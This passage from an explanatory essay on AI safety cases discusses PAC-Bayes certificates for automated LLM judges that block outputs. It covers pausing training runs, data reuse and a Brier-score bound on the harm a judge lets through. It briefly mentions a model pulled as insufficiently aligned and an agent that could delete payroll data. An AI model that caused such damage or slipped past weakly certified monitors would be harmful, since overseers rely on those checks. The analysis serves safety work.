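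The last question needs an answer before deployment. OpenAI's guidelines require a plan for pausing all affected training runs if a new problem, such as a security hole, invalidates the safety case. The company running the chatbot could name one person who must withdraw the judge's certificate when the system prompt changes. It could also decide in advance whether the chatbot stays online while the team labels a new sample.

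Good answers to every question would still not amount to a safety case. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point about OpenAI's guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He calls them a good list to aim for, but doesn't think following all of them would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

### Why use the bound at all?

A defender of these bounds can accept that they reveal nothing about goals and still want them for monitors and other fine-tuned components. Companies already use automated judges to decide which outputs to block. A judge's benchmark score depends on the same conditions as a certificate, but a team can easily quote the score without stating those conditions. To compute a certificate, the team has to identify the exact file and state which distribution the sample represents, so a reviewer can see when the claim no longer applies.

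The strongest practical argument for these certificates is that they let a team reuse its data. It could train 50 versions on the same sample, study each one's mistakes and use them to improve the next. All 50 certificates would hold at once with 95% probability, as long as each included the full description of its adaptor. A held-out test doesn't allow this reuse, so a team could use certificates throughout development and save one untouched test set for the version it deploys. This would partly meet the demand from Feakins and colleagues that a safety case cover the whole life of a system.

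The same method can check the probabilities that a judge reports, which companies use to decide whether to block an answer or send it to a person. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* bounds the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's reported probability and the correct label (0 or 1). For the chatbot's judge, the limit is 0.138, compared with 0.25 for a judge that always reports 50%. If the judge gives a harmful answer at most a 10% chance of being harmful, the squared error is at least 0.81, so such answers can make up at most 17% of the traffic. A company that automatically approved everything rated below 10% would have a certified limit on the harm it let through, but that limit is far too weak for an agent that could delete the only copy of the payroll.
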